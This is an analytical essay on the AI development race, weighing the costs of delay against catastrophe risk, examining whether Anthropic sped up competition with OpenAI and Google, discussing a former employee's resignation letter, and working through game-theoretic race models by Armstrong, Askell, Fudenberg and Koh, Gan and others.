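If AI would save lives, delaying it would let people die. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died a few years before a cure for his disease arrived. About 60 million people die each year. If powerful AI would prevent half of those deaths, postponing it by a year would lead to 30 million more deaths, the same expected toll as a 0.375-percentage-point rise in the chance of killing everyone. A year's delay is worth it if it lowers that chance by more than this amount.

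This reply could justify going ahead only if the risk is already low or delay wouldn't reduce it much. At a risk of 0.2%, a year's delay would lose more lives than it saved even if it removed all the danger. At 10%, the bottom of Amodei's range, it would save more lives than it lost even if it removed only a twenty-fifth of the danger. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for waiting. Doctors and scientists could also keep using existing models during a pause on new capabilities, so the number of lives lost to delay is probably lower than 30 million.

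Another common reply is that refusing doesn't remove the risk, because someone else will take it. This is roughly true of a single customer or engineer. It is as if every taxi driver in town meant to jump the bridge and the passengers couldn't get out. They should pick the best driver, but also phone the bridge keeper and ask him to lower the barrier. Choosing a driver doesn't make the jump acceptable or give the driver permission to go faster. Häggström similarly writes of companies that an explanation for a behaviour is not automatically an excuse for it.

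The reply is weaker for governments, since the United States can stop all of its own developers at once. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't closely follow American labs. If American labs held back new models, Chinese labs would have less to copy and might slow down too. ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions on computing power or automated research would probably reduce the United States' lead but not eliminate it.

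A company can also test whether its refusal would change anything. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading lab stop its capabilities research, move those staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody follows. The harm to the lab would be limited, though one with a three-week lead could soon lose first place. Irving recognises that such a pause is hard to agree on, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing. Still, a developer that has never tried such a pause knows less about its rivals than the reply assumes.

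Nobody can consent on behalf of the whole world, and some defenders conclude that developers can't be blamed for going ahead without consent. Häggström agrees that the medical rule of informed consent doesn't apply to AI development. Requiring individual consent would give each of eight billion people a veto, and almost no large project could proceed. He thinks developers need democratic consent instead, from voters who understand the risk and have had a chance to make it an election issue.

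Obsolete argues that a legitimate process would begin with whether to build the technology at all. Anthropic once asked around 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles it gives Claude, but the company decided what to do with their answers and didn't ask whether Claude should exist. Amodei would like some form of joint oversight by elected governments but says it would take years. Saunders's rule is useful here because it requires only the broadest authority available. A company that can't consult the whole world can still brief a legislature or give independent people a real say in whether to proceed.

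A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient without consent because waiting could be fatal and the patient would almost certainly agree. A developer that went ahead on these grounds would have to show that waiting was too dangerous for humanity and that people would agree if asked. Waiting a year would lead to many deaths but wouldn't endanger everyone, unless a more reckless developer used the time to get ahead. On consent, Häggström cites polls suggesting that most people in Western countries want AI development to slow down.

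## Whether a careful newcomer speeds up the race

In the break-even rule for joining, *a* is the risk that a newcomer adds by making everyone go faster. Nobody can measure it directly, but there is a record of how rivals responded when a careful developer appeared or moved ahead. A rival may release a model sooner or build a better one sooner. An early release can speed up later models by attracting customers and investors, but it may only make an existing model available earlier.

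### From DeepMind to GPT-3

OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google's DeepMind. OpenAI also sped up AI only if Google would have moved more slowly without it. Some evidence suggests it would have. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, but Google didn't launch a chatbot for the general public until 2023. On the other hand, in 2015 DeepMind was already trying to build AGI and Google was designing its own AI chips.

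The next push came from inside OpenAI, where several of Anthropic's future founders worked out scaling laws in 2019. These laws predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. Anthropic says the same team led the effort to train GPT-3. The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a history of OpenAI, reports that Dario Amodei wanted to train it on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, while some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. He argued that OpenAI should build bigger models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. OpenAI published the scaling laws in January 2020 and a description of GPT-3 that May, so rivals could read both.

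According to Hao, DeepMind put more resources into language models because of GPT-3. Researchers at Google and Meta asked for the same, but their executives mostly held back until ChatGPT was released.

How much time GPT-3 saved the field depends on when someone else would have built a model that size. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019, and a year later Microsoft announced a model with 17 billion. If the largest models had kept growing at that rate, one would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion in early 2021, about eight months after GPT-3 did. This estimate assumes that someone would have paid for such a model and that GPT-2 would still have existed. Amodei had co-led GPT-2 too, and without it others might have started later.

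These models show what careful people did at OpenAI, but the models predate Anthropic. Anthropic's founders took some of OpenAI's most experienced people with them when they left, which may have slowed OpenAI down.

### The unreleased Claude and ChatGPT

A Reuters investigation from June 2026, republished by Inside Retail, is the best evidence on what Anthropic achieved by not releasing the Claude it trained in spring 2022. Four people told Reuters that OpenAI already had staff working on a "super-assistant" and had at one point considered launching it in March 2023, alongside GPT-4. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot and ordered his staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later, on 30 November.

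If OpenAI would otherwise have released its chatbot with GPT-4, which came out on 14 March 2023, rumours about Claude brought the chatbot forward by 104 days. Anthropic could have this effect without releasing Claude, because OpenAI only had to believe that it might.

Whether Anthropic hastened or delayed the chatbot boom depends on the comparison. If Anthropic had never existed, the boom might have begun in March 2023 instead of November 2022. If the company had released Claude as soon as it was trained, the boom might have begun in the spring or summer of 2022, so Anthropic's restraint may have delayed it by several months.

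Both comparisons need further assumptions. The public might have ignored Claude, and OpenAI might have abandoned its March plan for some other reason. OpenAI could have been alarmed by Character.AI, a start-up founded by former Google engineers that had opened its chatbot to the public that September, or by something from Google. The rumours also can't explain why OpenAI built GPT-4, which went on to lead for a year, because it finished training in August 2022, before the rumours.

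ChatGPT's effect on Google is much clearer. Its management declared a "code red" and merged the company's two main AI labs into Google DeepMind to build what became Gemini. Hao reports that Chinese companies and investors also began enthusiastically funding very large models only after ChatGPT showed that people would pay for them.

The 104 days give a rough figure for *a*. Suppose that an extra year of preparation before powerful AI arrives would lower the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points (an invented number), and that the whole boom would otherwise have run the same course 104 days later. Then the rumours added about 0.6 points of risk. A careful and influential developer could easily justify that, since its limit in the earlier example was 4.4 points. But if competition had reduced the developer's care and influence, the added risk would use up its entire limit.

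### What Anthropic said about the frontier

In a March 2023 document, Anthropic said it generally didn't publish its capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also warned against being so cautious that safety-minded researchers only ever worked on models far behind the frontier. It didn't promise in the document to keep its products behind its rivals'.

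Some people heard stronger assurances in private. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, came away from talking to Amodei believing there was a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", a phrase that a commenter on *Anthropic AI made the right call* quotes. The writer Gwern Branwen spoke to Amodei in late October 2022, a few weeks before the rumours about Claude reached OpenAI. He understood that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research but sell only second-best ones, waiting for someone else to move first. An Anthropic employee told a commenter on *Anthropic's core views on AI safety* that the company wanted to be near the front, but not at the very front, to avoid accelerating the race.

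Evan Hubinger recalled that when he was trying to understand the company's strategy before joining, he never got the impression that it wouldn't advance the state of the art. The strategy seemed looser to him, with the company thinking carefully about when to release models and improving them for the sake of safety research.

These accounts are compatible if Amodei was describing a plan and some listeners took it for a promise. He may instead have told investors what they wanted to hear, as some critics allege, but there is no public record of his exact words. Either way, a company that benefits from people believing it will hold back should tell them when it changes its plans.

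Anthropic's first two public models fitted the plan because both were weaker than GPT-4, but Claude 3 Opus did not, because it took first place on the ECI. It went on sale in March 2024, though Epoch dates it to February. Anthropic said at launch that the Claude 3 models set "new industry benchmarks". Defenders replied that a newer version of GPT-4 still did better on some tests, so the advance was small. A small advance might satisfy a promise not to "meaningfully" advance the frontier, but a customer choosing the best model, or a rival losing customers, would hardly have cared that it was small.

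### What a strong rival does to spending

*Anthropic AI made the right call* defends the release of Claude 3 by arguing that it could slow the race. If OpenAI alone had the best model, it could charge high prices, and investors would invest heavily in it. If several companies have comparable models, investors can't tell which will win, and they expect competition to reduce everyone's profits.

A standard economic model of contests shows when this works. Suppose *n* equal companies compete for a prize worth *V*, and each company's chance of winning is its share of total spending. Together they spend

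*V*(*n* − 1)/*n*

A company on its own has no reason to hurry and spends nothing. Two companies together spend half of the prize, *V*, and three spend two-thirds of it. A third company therefore speeds up the race unless its arrival shrinks the prize by at least a quarter. A ninth company raises total spending only from 7/8 to 8/9 of *V*, so a fall of about 1.6% in the prize would cancel out the increase.

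If this model is roughly right, the second serious competitor does the most to start a race, which counts against the decision of OpenAI's founders to enter a field they thought Google dominated. Later newcomers do less harm and may even do some good. But the model assumes that companies can spend as much as they like and that the prize is easy to value. ChatGPT made investors think the prize was much larger than they had supposed, and a newcomer that does this speeds up everyone, however many competitors there already are.

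After Claude 3, OpenAI and Anthropic each reacted to the other. OpenAI launched GPT-4o ten weeks later, though it must have begun work on the model before it saw Claude 3. Around the end of 2024, Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because OpenAI had done well with them. A year later, Anthropic released a powerful update to its programming tool, Claude Code, and OpenAI put more resources into its own, Codex. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI-testing company Arena, told Reuters that whenever one of the two releases something, the bet is that the other will soon follow. They also raced to go public, filing for their offerings a week apart.

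### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh worked at Anthropic during the later part of this race, from October 2024 to the late summer of 2026. He trained models to operate computers, then led a team that built tools for the company's researchers. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), published on 26 November and updated on 1 December, he writes that he resigned partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off for Anthropic's existence.

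Zarkesh describes a strategy that drifted in three stages. At first, Anthropic wasn't sure that it should do capabilities research at all. Then it aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Eventually, it came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He thinks each step followed from the belief that Anthropic was more likely than its competitors to do good, since anyone who believes this has an altruistic reason to keep Anthropic ahead. It disturbed him that any decision that risked falling behind needed such a strong case.

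He says competition also weakened safety policies. He cites Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause on its own, and its policy on zero data retention, under which a developer keeps no record of a business customer's requests. Anthropic had decided to stop offering zero data retention but reversed the decision. Records make misuse easier to catch, but many customers don't want a supplier to keep them.

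Zarkesh saw only the last part of this drift, so his account of the early years must be second-hand. But the public record broadly supports him. In 2023, Anthropic said it didn't want to speed up progress in capabilities, and by 2026 it was using its models to help build their successors.

He thinks Anthropic has significantly accelerated the race in three ways. The first is advancing the frontier. Anthropic has held first place on Epoch's index several times, so it has clearly done this in the narrow sense of having the best models available. But leads are now so short that a rival would often have reached the same level within weeks.

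The second way Anthropic could speed up the race is by helping China through distillation, since Chinese labs can train their models on Claude's answers. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs would be about seven months further behind if they couldn't closely follow American ones, which suggests how much they gain from all American developers together. Anthropic's share depends on what they could have copied instead. If they could have learned nearly as much from OpenAI's model, Claude's absence would have slowed them only a little. It would have slowed them more in programming if Claude was well ahead there.

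The third way a careful newcomer could speed up the race is by pressing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's response to Claude Code is some evidence for this, since AI systems that write code well can do much of the work of AI research. But OpenAI announced its goal of an automated research intern in October 2025, around the time Anthropic was pulling ahead in programming, so the order of events doesn't show which company was pressing the other.

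Zarkesh is more worried about cooperation than about any of these. He calls Anthropic's views of its competitors and of China "dogmatic and hawkish", and thinks they have made agreements harder to reach. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) partly supports him. It reports that Anthropic was more openly confrontational than OpenAI, even where the two disagreed only slightly, and was isolated in nearly every major policy fight. But some of that isolation is hardly evidence of hawkishness, because it came from Anthropic's support for regulation and its stand against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

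### A reason to keep distrusting rivals

In the most original part of the letter, Zarkesh worries that Anthropic has an incentive to keep a low opinion of its competitors, and of Altman in particular. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it doesn't trust anyone else to lead, so its own acceleration would be harder to defend if it came to think better of OpenAI.

The break-even rule shows the size of this incentive. For the careful and influential developer, *q* was 0.3, so each point of risk it attributes to its rivals lets it justify another 0.3 points of acceleration. If it thinks an ordinary rival would bring a 20% risk of catastrophe, its limit is 4.4 points. If it lowers the estimate to 14%, the limit falls to 2.6 points. The developer makes this estimate itself, and it hears about its rivals' conduct partly from people who left them in anger.

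Zarkesh thinks individuals feel the same pressure. People who see themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work might be harmful, and he found it "deeply unsettling" himself. The possibility became harder to dismiss the more he saw competitors share Anthropic's concerns. He says he didn't fully appreciate his own motivated reasoning until he had left and spoken to hundreds of people outside.

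A belief can be true even when someone has an incentive to hold it. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and had reasons for leaving. Zarkesh accepts this, according to IT Home, a Chinese technology site that relayed Business Insider's report on the letter. He says he too was frightened by OpenAI's apparent carelessness about some risks, though he now thinks he was too prejudiced against Altman. Rivals can also have the opposite incentive, to appear trustworthy when a slowdown would suit them.

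One test of Anthropic's distrust is whether good behaviour by a rival reduces it. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published its models' losses, which measure how badly a model predicts text, and proposed using them as part of a shared way to measure and limit progress. Labs normally guard these figures closely. Zarkesh calls the disclosure "a true olive branch", because OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate, and he criticises Amodei for giving it a single sentence in an essay. He concedes that OpenAI may expect a limit based on losses to work in its favour, and that a low loss is only a rough sign of how much harm a model could do. Anthropic could reasonably object to the proposal on those grounds. But Zarkesh worries that every proposal will face reasonable objections, and that even Anthropic may be unable to separate them from its commercial interests.

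He believes that the company's founding premise was sincere and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. He praises the company's alignment research, the precedents it has set for safety and transparency, and its work on regulation and raising awareness of the risks. He also says it deserves great credit for bringing in outside evaluators, delaying its next pretraining run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety.

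He wants Anthropic to question its beliefs about its rivals, but he doesn't ask it to close. He also wants Amodei and Altman to spend more time talking, and he urges his former colleagues to meet people from elsewhere in the industry. Faisal (2026) reports in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* that Anthropic declined to comment to Business Insider on the letter.

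### Whether the newcomer changed only who led

The opposite view is that the race would have gone about as fast without Anthropic, with another company in front. Its rivals had plenty of money. In July 2023, Vox put Anthropic's total funding at $1.45 billion and OpenAI's at over $11 billion. About $400 million of Anthropic's money came from Google, which had its own chips, its own lab and a search business to protect from ChatGPT. Google and DeepMind had also trained language models larger than GPT-3 before ChatGPT appeared.

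This is good evidence that rivals could have raced without Anthropic, but it doesn't show that they would have hurried. Google had most of what it needed to launch a chatbot before November 2022 and didn't launch one. Anthropic's own plans also fit poorly with the idea that it was just keeping up. Vox reported that in 2023 Anthropic hoped to raise up to $5 billion to build models that "could begin to automate large portions of the economy".

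The two readings fit different periods. Newcomers probably mattered most when few companies were competing, so the case that OpenAI sped up the race is stronger than the case that Anthropic did. Anthropic's best-documented effect is the 104-day change in a release date. Anthropic's effect on how fast models have improved since 2024 is much less certain, because the field was crowded by then and OpenAI often surpassed its own models.

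The most useful evidence for deciding between these readings would be dated internal plans from before and after a rival's launch, like the March 2023 plan that Reuters uncovered. If companies brought forward only their launch dates, newcomers mainly changed when the public got each model. If they also started training runs earlier or bought more chips than planned, newcomers sped up the technology itself. If other labs published their losses as OpenAI did, and included dates, anyone could check whether each lab improved faster after a rival moved ahead.

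The effect on investment depends on where Anthropic's backers would otherwise have put their money, which their records from each funding round might show. To judge the effect of distillation, it would help to know how much of the Chinese labs' training data came from Claude, and whether the labs' progress slowed when they lost access to Claude but could still use its rivals.

Deliberate delays, such as Anthropic's with Mythos and OpenAI's training pause in the summer of 2026, offer another test. If competitors' plans from those months show that they relaxed their schedules, the companies had been speeding each other up. If their plans didn't change, a single developer has little effect on the pace, whether it speeds up or slows down.

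## How competition changes what developers spend on safety

A developer with a rival close behind can buy more chips, release a model early, or spend less time and money on safety. Most formal models of AI races are about the choice to spend less on safety. The best known dates from 2013 and is simple enough to work through by hand.

### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The race has these rules:

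- Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random from between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team picks a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- The team with the highest c − s wins, so every bit of safety slows a team down.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI.

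The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters more than risk-taking, because the gaps between teams are often too wide to close by skimping on safety.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing less than s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of just under s − Δ, so that is what it can expect to get. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking pays when

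s − Δ > s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore afford safety of at most Δ/e, or total safety if Δ/e is more than 1. This is the limit that Armstrong and his co-authors give.

For example, suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead and e is 1. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, the runner-up could win with just under 0.3, and would prefer that to losing and getting nothing. To keep the runner-up from winning, the leader has to lower its safety to 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster, even though it would rather be safer.

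When μ is 1, the capabilities of n teams are random points on a line from 0 to 1. They divide it into n + 1 parts of equal average length, so the average lead is 1/(n + 1). That is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. If e is also 1, safety equals the lead, and the average risk of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five. The table shows what happens when enmity falls from 1 to 0.5:

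| Teams | Average lead | Risk at full enmity | Risk if only the runner-up's enmity halves | Risk if everyone's enmity halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 67% | 42% | 42% |
| 5 | 1/6 | 83% | 75% | 67% |

Halving the runner-up's enmity doubles the level of safety that the leader can maintain. With two teams, the risk falls to 42% rather than 33% because a leader that is more than 0.5 ahead reaches total safety and can't use the rest of its lead to reduce the risk further. With five teams, reducing the runner-up's enmity helps less because the leader often has to worry about the third team instead.

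Doubling μ, which measures how much skill matters, lowers the risk exactly as much as halving every team's enmity, but the technology largely determines μ. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging teams. Zarkesh's account of Anthropic's distrust of OpenAI describes a real case of such enmity.

### Where a careful team does most good

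The limit of Δ/e doesn't depend on how cautious the leader is. A leader that greatly fears disaster chooses the same level of safety as one that hardly thinks about it, because if it chose more, the runner-up would overtake it and build a less safe AI. That risk is the usual argument for staying at the frontier, but the model shows that a careful leader might gain little safety by staying there.

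A cautious team lowers the risk more when it is in second place. A runner-up that would be content to see the leader win safely has an enmity of zero and never cuts corners to overtake, so the leader only has to stay ahead of the third team. In a five-team race where the other teams have full enmity, the leader's average lead over the nearest team trying to overtake it doubles to 1/3, and the risk falls from 83% to 67%.

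The runner-up would do exactly as much good by quitting. If the leader quit, the second and third teams would become the top two, with an average gap of 1/6 between them, and the average risk would still be 83%. If the third, fourth or fifth team quit, the risk would not change. These results follow from the same limit, though Armstrong and colleagues don't work through them.

OpenAI's Charter promise to assist a careful rival would have brought its enmity towards that rival close to zero. Under the model's assumptions, such a promise is most valuable when it comes from the company in second place.

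### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make the race more dangerous. They compare a race in which every team's capabilities are known with one in which each team knows only its own, and one in which no team knows even that. They thought the last case was a fair description of AI research in 2013, when no one knew how hard the problem was, although no team is completely ignorant of its own ability.

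A team that knows nothing chooses a safety of μ/(en), capped at 1. A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1, so weak teams take the biggest risks. For two teams, the average risk of disaster is:

| What teams know | μ = 1, e = 1 | μ = 2, e = 1 | μ = 1, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 42% |

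In the model, the race is safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, regardless of how much skill matters to winning (μ) or how much enmity there is between teams (e). Those two factors determine whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's. When teams know only their own, only a weak team would be a dangerous winner, and weak teams seldom win if skill matters a lot. When everyone's capability is known, even a strong leader cuts corners on safety if the runner-up is close. But if enmity is low, a runner-up that can see the leader is well ahead may decide to let it win.

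Adding teams raises the risk if capabilities are public or completely unknown. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%.

### What the model leaves out

The teams in this model have no customers and earn nothing until the race ends. A company that already sells models risks losing customers and income after an accident, as well as the prize. A reader commenting on the paper in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion, objected that developers have to make AI safe in at least some respects for it to work in the real world, and suggested adding a government regulator.

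The model also leaves out lawsuits and shared research. The winner loses its prize in a disaster but faces no other penalty, so at full enmity a team that expects to lose has no reason to take precautions. Every precaution in the model slows a team down, whereas a real developer might become safer with almost no loss of speed by copying a published safety method.

The teams also choose their safety once and never deal with each other again, so no team can reward restraint or punish its absence. They differ in skill, but they all have the same enmity and fear a disaster equally. Teams that feared a disaster more would behave like teams with lower enmity, because their choices depend on how bad a rival's victory looks compared with a disaster. Identical players are also common in later work. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two identical players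 who can't change the rate of safety learning, and lists both assumptions among its limitations.

Most of these omissions make the race look more dangerous. One makes it look safer, because in the model only the winner can cause a disaster, while in reality a losing company could too. The percentages are useful for comparing cases, but not as forecasts.

### What customers and courts will pay for

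Drug companies also gain a lot from being first, but they haven't raced each other to the bottom on safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, think the most likely reason is that customers, courts and regulators have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. The three authors, who were all at OpenAI, argue that the same forces apply to AI companies but are weaker.

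Competition can still raise spending on a good deal of safety work, because companies that neglect reliability lose sales to more reliable competitors. A model that follows instructions and admits what it doesn't know is a better product. A business that lets an AI agent manage its files wants one that won't delete them, and it will probably change suppliers after a bad accident.

Speed may also be worth less than race models assume. Askell and colleagues point out that a company entering a market late can use the leader's research, see what customers want and wait for the rules to become clear. They cite work arguing that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. Their own analysis assumes that going first brings at least a moderate advantage, which they present as one of the more pessimistic cases.

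But customers can pay extra for safety only if they can recognise it, and few can judge a complex model before something goes wrong. The developer may not know how safe its model is either. Regulators also have difficulty judging safety, and a company that dislikes one country's rules may be able to move to another. Customers sometimes want less safety, too, as Anthropic's reversal on zero data retention suggests.

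Developers have the least incentive to prevent very large-scale harm to strangers. As an invented example, suppose a company is worth $500 billion and its model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the owners can lose only what the company is worth, so their expected loss is $0.5 billion. A $1 billion safeguard that removed the danger would prevent expected damage worth fifty times its cost, but the owners would still lose money on it. Insurance doesn't solve this, because the damage may be more than any insurer could cover.

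Sudden progress would weaken the commercial incentives further. Askell and colleagues suggest that a company whose system was years ahead of the next best might be able to undermine its competitors or seize resources, and would then have little need for its customers' goodwill. Lawsuits would also come too late if the company's first serious accident were a catastrophe.

### Investors and chip suppliers

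A developer that wants to spend more on safety than customers will pay for has to find the money elsewhere. Training a frontier model is very expensive, and developers get much of the money and many of the chips from investors and large technology companies. Some critics conclude that a safety-minded company has almost no freedom. If it kept an expensive model off the market for reasons beyond its legal liability, its backers could support a less careful rival. It would then have to behave like any other profit-maximising company or stop competing, whatever its founders believed.

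The critics' favourite example is OpenAI's attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. Microsoft, its main investor and supplier of computing power, had no seat on the board at the time, but it offered to hire him and the staff who wanted to follow him, and within days he was back in charge. OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI also reportedly struggled to get computing power when it was scarce.

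Altman's reinstatement at OpenAI shows that a board can't easily overrule the people who supply a company's money and chips. It is weaker evidence that investors forced OpenAI to neglect safety. Most of OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave with Altman, which would have left the board with little to govern. The board had also accused Altman of a lack of candour and had not presented his removal as a decision about a dangerous model.

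Investors seem to allow some restraint, since Anthropic's recent delays didn't stop it from selling shares to the public in November 2026. But it had popular products to sell in the meantime, so nobody yet knows how investors would react to a year-long delay, or to one by a company running out of money.

Investors don't always want a faster race. Someone who owned equal stakes in every frontier developer would gain nothing when one took business from another, but would lose on all of them in a catastrophe. Google is partly in this position, because it has invested in Anthropic and also competes with it. But most investors have much more money in one developer than in its rivals, so they want that one to win.

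### When cooperation pays

Most developers would prefer a safer race if they could be sure that the others would slow down too. Askell and colleagues describe their choice with four payoffs. A company gets *a* if both it and its rival are careful, *b* if only it is careful, *c* if only the rival is careful, and *d* if neither is. If it thinks the rival will be careful with probability *p*, being careful pays when

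*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

The probability *p* measures trust. Suppose that *a* is 4, *b* is 0, *c* is 3 and *d* is 1. The company should then be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. A small change in any of the payoffs lowers the trust it needs:

| Change | What it means | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 50% |
| *a* rises to 4.5 | Mutual care brings bigger gains | 40% |
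| *b* rises to 0.5 | Being the only careful company costs less | 33% |
| *c* falls to 2.5 | Exploiting a careful rival brings less | 40% |
| *d* falls to 0.5 | Mutual carelessness is worse | 33% |

Askell and her co-authors think these four factors, along with trust itself, make cooperation more likely. Public policy can affect several at once. A fine for careless development, for example, lowers both *c* and *d*, which makes cutting corners less attractive whatever the rival does.

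If *c* were 5, no amount of trust would be enough, because a company would do better by cutting corners whatever its rival did. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a collective action problem. People disagree about whether it describes AI, and one LessWrong post is titled *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. The answer depends partly on how likely a company thinks a catastrophe is. If it would rather fall behind than take part in a reckless race, *b* is higher than *d*, and the game is not a prisoner's dilemma.

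Even in a prisoner's dilemma, companies can cooperate if they expect to meet again. Suppose *c* is 5 and both companies stay careful until one cuts corners, after which both always do. The company that cuts corners first gets 5 instead of 4 in that round, but 1 instead of 4 in every later round. A company does at least as well on average by staying careful if each round has at least a one-in-four chance of being followed by another.

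Developers release models often enough to compete over many rounds. But Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single round, which would weaken their reason to cooperate. A company that expected its next model to begin rapid recursive self-improvement might treat the current round as the last.

An experiment supports parts of both this account and the 2013 model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants took their opponents' earlier actions into account, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. People playing a game risk much less than companies do, and they have no investors or safety staff to answer to. Still, the result is a reason to watch a developer's conduct most closely just after it has fallen behind.

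### When danger makes firms hold back

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result than the 2013 model. It shows that two firms interested only in profit may hold back without being told to if the danger is great enough.

Each firm in their model can change its speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety advances by itself at a steady speed, *g*, between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety, a disaster may occur, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. In the simplest version, the rate of disaster, λ, is the same however far ahead of safety the leader is. If strategies depend only on the current state of the race, there are three possibilities:

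- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), constant racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.
- If λ is between that figure and (1 − *g*)α, the firms may either race or hold back.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, restraint is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

In an equilibrium, no firm would gain by changing its strategy alone. If α is 2, β is 1 and *g*, the rate at which safety advances, is 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so the firms race at a disaster rate of 0.3. If *g* is 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and the firms can hold back at the same disaster rate, because each gives up less growth by waiting for safety to catch up.

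In the 2013 model, a disaster leaves a runner-up at full enmity no worse off, because losing the race is just as bad. In this model, a firm in second place still earns profits that a disaster would take away. But neither firm pays for safety, since safety advances at speed *g* whatever they do. If competition led them to cut the research that moves safety forward, *g* would fall and racing would become more likely. The model also offers little reassurance about firms that consider the danger small, because those are the firms that race.

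Fudenberg and Koh also find that openness helps. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a model, it can build a lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain unless the danger is very high. They suggest letting outside evaluators track work inside the companies. Their finding on openness is almost the opposite of the 2013 result because firms in their model can react to each other. Teams in the 2013 model choose only once and can use information about a rival to decide how much to skimp on safety. Firms that keep adjusting can also use it to notice when a rival stops holding back. Real developers respond to each other within weeks, so the newer model is probably the better guide to openness.

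### More firms, more money and more safety spending

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds that if every developer immediately published every discovery about capabilities, they would slow to the pace they would choose together, since none could get ahead. Gan admits that real publication falls short of this because it comes late, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what is published.

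Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As in most of the 2013 cases, more firms mean more danger, because each puts a larger share into speed. In a crowded market, firms may even race for something they expect to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that they do so "because other firms are racing." A firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe that someone else caused.

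In an invented example, three equal firms compete for a prize worth 10. Their race has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each firm would lose 100, and one firm's exit wouldn't change that chance. A firm that stays out expects to lose 15. A firm that takes part expects to lose only 12.2, because it has a one-in-three chance of winning the prize if there is no catastrophe, which is worth about 2.8. Every firm therefore takes part, although all would be better off if nobody did. This could explain why executives ask for regulation while they go on racing, without assuming that they are either selfless or insincere.

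In this model, giving firms more resources always speeds up AI, but it can also make AI safer if there are only a few firms, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. Limiting developers' computing power therefore may not reduce the risk.

Forcing developers to spend more on safety may reduce risk only slightly if they respond by doing more capabilities research. Gan imagines three labs that each use 50% of their computing power for capabilities research and 5% for safety, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a rule raised every lab's safety share to 25%, the labs would raise their research share to 75%, and the risk would fall only to 54%. If the labs were also under a common limit on capabilities research, the risk would be 4%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to do little to slow development. Under this voluntary agreement of September 2026,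 six companies promised internal controls and outside audits but no limit on speed.

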